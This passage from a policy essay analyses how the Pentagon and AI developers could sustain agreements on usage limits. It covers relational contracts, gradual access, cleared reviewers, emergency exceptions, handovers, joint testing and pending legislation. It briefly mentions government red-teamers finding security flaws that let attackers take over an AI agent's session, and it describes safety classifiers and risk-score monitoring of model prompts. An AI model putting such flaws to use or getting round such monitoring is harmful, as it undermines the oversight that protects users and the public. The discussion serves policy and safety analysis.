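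The sample probably makes the industry look friendlier to the Pentagon than it is. The respondents were all volunteers, and three-quarters of the firms had already worked for the Pentagon. Bowne was a lawyer in the US armed forces and told participants about his work for the Pentagon, which may have discouraged criticism. About 84 per cent of the firms were small businesses, and many sold narrow products such as image recognition. A start-up that depends on one military contract may answer differently from a frontier developer with hundreds of millions of users.

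Executives may also be more comfortable with military work than their engineers are. In a survey published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2020, most AI professionals were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, but concern about how the Pentagon would use the results was an important reason to refuse. Bowne also cites a survey by James Ryseff and colleagues, which found that technologists were considerably more comfortable with AI that soldiers supervise than with fully autonomous systems. Anthropic made a similar distinction in 2026.

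All three surveys predate the January memo and the ban on Anthropic, either of which may have changed opinions. The employees' letters at Google and OpenAI suggest that some engineers have become more suspicious, but people who sign a letter are even less representative than people who volunteer for a survey. Executives, by contrast, might have concluded that it is safer to keep their doubts private. If so, they could express more trust in a new survey even though they have less.

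### From roses to classified networks

The studies are most useful for predicting how well developers will serve the Pentagon. A developer that expects more orders has reason to fix faults quickly and send good engineers, just as Acea's contractors had reason to secure their sites. Secrecy is only a small obstacle, because the agency can see how the model performs even if the public can't. But Acea could list nearly everything it wanted from a contractor, which an agency can't do when it buys a general-purpose model.

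The finding about wider advertising is harder to apply to frontier AI developers, because it depended on unfamiliar firms underbidding better ones for small jobs, and the Pentagon already knows every leading developer. The risk of attracting weak bidders is more relevant to the smaller companies that adapt models for particular military tasks. Price is also a poor measure of the effects of competition among the leading developers, since they compete partly on how few limits they place on the use of their models.

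The studies offer very little evidence about red lines, because none of them measured whether a customer respected a limit on the use of something it had already received. Acea's contractors and the coffee exporters were suppliers deciding whether to perform. The promise the rose buyers had to keep was to pay, and a grower knows within weeks whether a buyer has paid. A developer can't tell that quickly whether a customer has respected a red line. A researcher who wanted to measure compliance with red lines in a classified system would have the same trouble getting the records as the developer.

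## Which arrangements could make cooperation last, and should it rest on trust?

Companies, hospitals and government agencies have tried several ways to make informal promises last. Few of these methods involved a customer's promise to limit its own use of a product, so they need adapting before they can protect a developer's red lines.

### Guiding principles and joint committees

Some relationships fail because the two sides understood different promises, or because each feels entitled to more than it gets. *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness* (Frydlinger and Hart, 2019) proposes to remedy both problems with a formal relational contract, a signed contract that sets out guiding principles, such as loyalty and equity, alongside the usual terms. Loyalty means giving the other side's interests the same weight as one's own, and equity means sharing rewards in proportion to each side's costs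 and risks.

The theory builds on Hart's earlier work with Moore on grievance. In the invented example, an agency could set a developer's fee anywhere from 10 to 20, and disappointment on both sides led to total losses of 5. Suppose the two sides have agreed on a principle of equity and, after discussing the developer's costs, both expect a fee between 14 and 16. The fee then falls short of their hopes by a combined 2 instead of 10, and the total loss drops to 1. The contract still leaves the fee open, so they can adjust it to events.

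Frydlinger and Hart's main case comes from Vancouver Island in Canada. Island Health, a public health authority, relies on South Island Hospitalists, a company of doctors who look after about 400 hospital patients a day. The two sides had held four contract negotiations before 2014, according to Vested (2022), an organisation that promotes this kind of contract. The next round ended in deadlock, and the contract was terminated. The authority's chief financial officer then suggested the new method, and Vested says the doctors agreed to a three-day workshop because they had "nothing to lose". Five doctors and five administrators worked out a new contract. According to Public Spend Forum (2019), joint committees now oversee different parts of it.

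Frydlinger and Hart consider the new contract a success where a conventional one had failed, and participants reported better relations and benefits for patients. The evidence is thin, because it comes mostly from people who took part in the process or promote it. Relations were also so bad in 2015 that they might have improved under any new contract. Frydlinger and Hart give figures for another case in an article with Kate Vitasek, who helped to develop the method. They report that Dell and FedEx, which handled Dell's returned computers, cut costs by 42 per cent within two years of signing a similar contract, but the method's supporters chose this case.

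A sceptic could object that "loyalty" is at least as vague as "as appropriate", the phrase Anthropic's lawyers regarded as a loophole. A developer can't see what an agency's analysts are doing, whereas a doctor and an administrator can both see when a ward is short of staff. A defence secretary also can't promise to give a company's interests the same weight as the country's.

But much of the benefit may come from the discussions that the principles require rather than from their wording. The Pentagon and Anthropic seem to have first discussed incoming missiles after working together for more than a year. A joint committee could have raised such a case in the first month, when neither side was angry. In the laboratory experiment by Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues, agreeing on principles helped pairs agree on quality but not on price. So a committee would probably find it easier to agree on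 how a limit works than on whether to have one.

In March the Pentagon was planning something similar for the whole industry. According to OpenAI, it would be a working group of leaders from AI developers, cloud providers and the Pentagon's policy and operational staff. Including operational staff is sensible, because the officials who buy a model often have no authority over the officers who use it. But the group would be a poor place to negotiate one company's red lines, because developers would be reluctant to reveal their terms to rivals, and agreeing on terms together could break antitrust law.

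### Starting small

Two sides that doubt each other's honesty can begin with little at stake. The economist Joel Watson analysed this approach in papers from 1999 and 2002. In his model, neither partner knows whether the other is honest or will eventually betray it. Two honest partners who are very suspicious at first can still build a relationship if they start with small enough stakes and raise them gradually.

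How quickly access grows matters as well as where it starts. Suppose the agency's leaders expect to leave soon and have an effective discount factor of only 0.3, too low for them to respect the limit at full access. The developer doesn't know this and starts by granting a tenth of full access. At that level, respecting the limit brings the agency 0.4 and breaking it brings 0.7. If access will rise to 14 per cent in the next period, waiting until then to break the limit is worth 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.98, or about 0.69, so the leaders break it immediately. The developer loses 0.2 instead of the 2 it would have lost at full access, and it learns not to expand access further. If access will instead double to 20 per cent, waiting is worth 0.82, so the leaders wait until they can gain more by breaking the limit.

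OpenAI has done some of this. It stayed out of classified work at first because it thought its safeguards were not ready, and its agreement left out intelligence agencies such as the NSA. But the Pentagon wants to move quickly. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, tells national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". It gives them 120 days to revise their purchasing so they can quickly bring in new models from several suppliers.

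The Pentagon widened its use of Anthropic's Claude over roughly two years without any reported breach, yet the relationship collapsed when it faced new terms and a war. An agency's good behaviour in small, calm tasks is weak evidence of how it will act when breaking a limit would benefit it much more. The developer could therefore widen access according to the kind of work rather than the time elapsed. An agency might begin with logistics and translation, and move on to intelligence analysis only after the two sides had rehearsed a crisis and examined the records of what each did.

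### What a developer could see

A trial period is informative for the developer only if the developer can tell whether the agency has kept its promise. OpenAI's approach is to keep cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop". Another option would be to use the risk scores that Claude Gov already recorded, although Anthropic could not read them.

A cleared reviewer could examine the prompts with the highest scores and tell the developer only how many had broken its policy. In the earlier example with a 30 per cent turnover rate, the developer had to discover about 38 per cent of breaches for the agency to keep its promise in calm times. A reviewer might detect that share without revealing any prompts to the developer. The reviewer could also recognise false alarms, such as a training exercise full of alarming questions, and prevent an unnecessary suspension.

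An agency has good reasons to hesitate, because even a monthly count could reveal that an operation was under way, and every extra person with access could leak information. Arms control offers a partial solution. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and international engineers developed instruments that could measure a secret nuclear component and show an inspector only a red or green light. They demonstrated the idea, but it never came into routine use, which suggests that governments find even a yes-or-no answer hard to share.

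The reviewer's employer also matters. Developer staff who work beside analysts for years may come to share their outlook, and the agency may suspect them of reporting to their company. The Pentagon's inspector general has the necessary clearances and works on neither side's project. But President Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others across the government, so a developer might doubt how independent the next one would be.

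### Exceptions that don't delay an operation

The Pentagon objected to having to call a supplier for permission in an emergency. An agency could instead act first and explain itself afterwards, as the Pentagon already does with its own rules. Its directive on autonomous weapons lets the deputy secretary waive the review process for an "urgent military need". Under the defence act for 2026, the Pentagon must then notify Congress within 30 days, identifying the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and how long it expects the waiver to last (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*).

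The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate on 2 June 2026, would normally require the Pentagon to notify Congress 15 days before it first used AI for a new category of high-risk work. In extraordinary circumstances, the Pentagon could instead notify Congress up to 48 hours after the first use, but it would have to explain why the delay was necessary.

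Both procedures are for informing Congress, but a contract could adapt them to inform a developer. A senior official would sign the exception, officers would act at once, and a cleared person at the developer would be told within two days. The Pentagon's main fear was that the developer could hold up an operation, and this arrangement would give the developer no way to do so.

A notice alone would not stop an agency from inventing emergencies. In the example based on Li and Matouschek's work, setting the limit aside gained the agency 3 in an ordinary week and 8 in a real crisis, and the developer had to impose a penalty to tell the two apart. A fixed allowance of exceptions could replace the penalty, so the developer would no longer have to punish an agency that was telling the truth. An agency that uses its last exception to gain 3 gives up the chance to gain 8 later, so it has reason to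 wait for a real crisis. If unused exceptions lapse at the end of the year, the agency will be tempted to use them up in December, but letting them carry over removes that temptation. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved more generally in 2007 that a quota over many similar decisions can make people report their needs honestly.

The allowance could still run out during a long war, forcing the two sides to renegotiate at a bad time. Exceptions can also become permanent. Basumallik and colleagues recommend that Congress require a new notice whenever the Pentagon extends a waiver beyond the expected date, and a contract would need a similar rule.

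Emergency exceptions are less suited to limits that a developer sets because its model is unreliable, since an emergency does not make the model more reliable. The two sides would do better to test whether the model can help stop a missile, and under what supervision, before an officer has to invoke the exception.

### An agreed handover

Officials fear that a supplier will leave in the middle of an operation, and suppliers now have reason to fear that the government will cut them off with a social media post. An agreed handover period would help with both. If either side left, the developer would keep the installed model available for perhaps six months, the agency would keep paying, and the existing limits would continue to apply.

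The government already uses handover periods, but it alone decides whether there will be one. A long-standing clause in federal service contracts can require a departing supplier to keep working for up to 90 days while a successor takes over. Trump's order of 27 February allowed six months for the Pentagon and some other agencies to replace Claude. Under the White House memorandum of June, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, but waivers of up to a year are allowed where an agency still needs the supplier. Amodei's offers to help the Pentagon move to another supplier could have become the basis for a mutual arrangement.

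A handover weakens the developer's deterrent against a breach. In the example with no rival and a 30 per cent turnover rate, the agency's future with the developer was worth 7.9. If the agency could keep the model for one more period after breaking the limit, it would keep about 2.7 of that value and lose only about 5.3. That loss would still deter a breach in calm times, when the temptation is 3, but the deterrent would be about a third weaker. The developer could restore part of the deterrent by withholding new models and engineers during the handover, since an AI model soon falls behind its rivals.

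The agency gets more from the bargain. A developer might win concessions worth 7 by threatening to stop its service in an emergency, but that threat isn't credible if the agency controls the model until the handover ends. A withdrawal date that the agency accepted when it signed would arguably count as the government approval that the June memorandum requires, though officials could reply that approval must be given at the time of withdrawal.

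### Testing models together

Joint technical work gives both sides the same evidence about a model. If only the agency knows the results, it can blame the developer for a failure that never happened. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. Its predecessor signed the first of these with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The next year, the center's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

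A good record with a civilian testing centre may count for less with the Pentagon than it once did. Nguyen, a former NSA official, argues in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Horowitz, that the June memorandum moves national security testing of models into the agencies and makes it a condition of the contract. The memorandum does not mention the centre. It calls for agencies to offer willing companies joint "red-team" exercises, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and for the NSA to help write standard testing methods.

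Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, went further than testing. The company needed to spot users seeking help with a nuclear weapon, but its staff could not lawfully see much of the information that makes a question dangerous. The agency's experts used their knowledge to write a list of warning signs that they could share. Anthropic then trained a classifier to separate dangerous conversations from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear medicine. In August 2025 it reported that the classifier was about 96 per cent accurate in early tests and was already running on Claude.

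Six months later the same agency sent Anthropic stop-work orders. It also told its teams to pause any work it funded that used the company's models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The project's success did not protect the relationship from a quarrel between the company and a different department. Anthropic can run a finished classifier on its own service without the agency, but it would need help from the agency's experts to learn of new warning signs. The later talks about Mythos suggest that technical ties at least help the two sides resume work once the anger has faded.

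Testing builds confidence in a model and its developer, but it can't show whether an agency will spy on Americans. It could make the other of Anthropic's two limits, the one on fully autonomous weapons, easier to negotiate. Anthropic objected to these weapons because of reliability, so the company and the Pentagon could have agreed on a test that would end the restriction when a model passed it. They would still have argued about the pass mark, but a dispute about error rates is easier to settle than one about who commands the armed forces.

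### Should suppliers set limits at all?

All these arrangements assume that a supplier should have some say in how an agency uses its model. The Pentagon and its supporters disagree. Thayer writes that "those most accountable to the American people" should define the terms of war, not companies that exist to make a profit. On this view, a stable partnership between the Pentagon and a developer could be worse than an unstable one, because it would let them settle in private what voters should decide.

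Tillipman, who is much more critical of the Pentagon, reaches a similar conclusion. Agreements with single companies bind only the parties that sign them, and they were not designed to provide the public debate and durability of a statute. Tillipman therefore wants Congress and the courts to settle the limits.

In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen of Oxford University adds that contracts leave out people whom neither party represents. She points out that neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners. This worries American allies, some of which use the same models. Britain's defence ministry, for example, gets Claude mainly through Palantir.

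One reply from developers is that they know how their models fail. As in Anthropic's case, this supports a limit on weapons better than a limit on surveillance.

They also reply that a company is free to decline to sell. Thayer accepts this, so the disagreement is about selling with conditions. The case against conditions is much stronger once the military depends on the product than before a contract is signed, when a customer that rejects a condition loses only a supplier.

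The D.C. Circuit's September ruling has made it riskier for developers to set conditions on their work. In a passage that CCIA highlights, Judge Henderson warned in dissent that any contractor able and willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable now becomes a certain risk. A developer with firm red lines may decide that refusing the work is safer than accepting it with conditions, which would leave the Pentagon with the developers that object least.

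The argument from accountability is also incomplete, because voters can't punish officials for a use of AI they never hear about, and Congress often learns little more. Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits because a statute would make the government's assurances more credible. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, largely approves of the June memorandum's emphasis on human responsibility but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Horowitz argues that rules about accountability work only if the people enforcing them respect institutional checks. Moving the decision from companies to government therefore replaces trust in companies with trust in officials, unless someone outside the executive branch can check what those officials do.

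### What Congress has done

Congress has begun to legislate, mainly through the defence authorisation act, which it passes nearly every year. Basumallik and colleagues describe the provisions already in force, and *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Senate committee's proposal for 2027. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two chambers' bills as they stood in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version but the Senate's was still the committee text.

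| Measure | Main provisions on military AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2026 | Notice to Congress when the Pentagon waives its autonomous weapons policy; a standard way of assessing AI models, due by June 2027 | In force |
| Senate committee's bill for 2027 | Human supervision of autonomous weapons, a means of stopping them and records of how they select targets; no AI decision to launch a nuclear weapon; a record of AI failures | Committee approved it in June |
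| House bill for 2027, as its committee drafted it | An updated Pentagon policy within a year of enactment, identifying the commanders responsible for each use of force | Full House had passed a version by mid-October |
| Gillibrand's bill | Written approval by a senior official before high-risk uses; notice to Congress; logs that allow later investigation | Referred to committee in June |

The measures in force are slow compared with the technology. The Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems, and a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have far fewer users. A system that a small team uses to choose targets, for instance, could fall below the threshold.

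The Senate committee's bill would put into law much of what Anthropic wanted on weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the Pentagon's existing directive, and explains the phrase in more detail. A law would be valuable because the directive is only a policy, which the June memorandum ordered Hegseth to update within 90 days. But Liang notes that the bill is less specific about domestic surveillance than several Democratic senators' proposals. It would therefore do least about the issue on which the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed most. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to add strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

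Gillibrand's bill comes closer. It defines "pattern-of-life analysis" as using data over time to work out a person's or group's habits, movements or associations. It also treats AI analysis of people in the United States as a high-risk use. The analyst who sorted thousands of phones by their most frequent locations would probably need the Pentagon's prior written approval for that kind of work. But an under secretary could give that approval, and the man who negotiated with Anthropic holds that rank.

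A statute would have a great advantage over a red line in a contract because it would change the meaning of "lawful" in every "any lawful use" clause at once. A developer could not win business by offering weaker terms and would not have to risk a designation by insisting on stronger ones. The limit would also survive a change of leaders at the Pentagon, which is the main threat to an informal promise in the repeated game.

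Secrecy would remain a problem, because the agency would still be the first to interpret the statute, and few outsiders would see what it did. One of those outsiders might be a cleared engineer from the developer. If a use breaks only the company's policy, the engineer can complain to a manager, who may lack the clearance to hear the details. If it breaks the law, the engineer can report it to an inspector general or to the congressional committees that oversee the agency, and federal law protects many contractor employees who do so.
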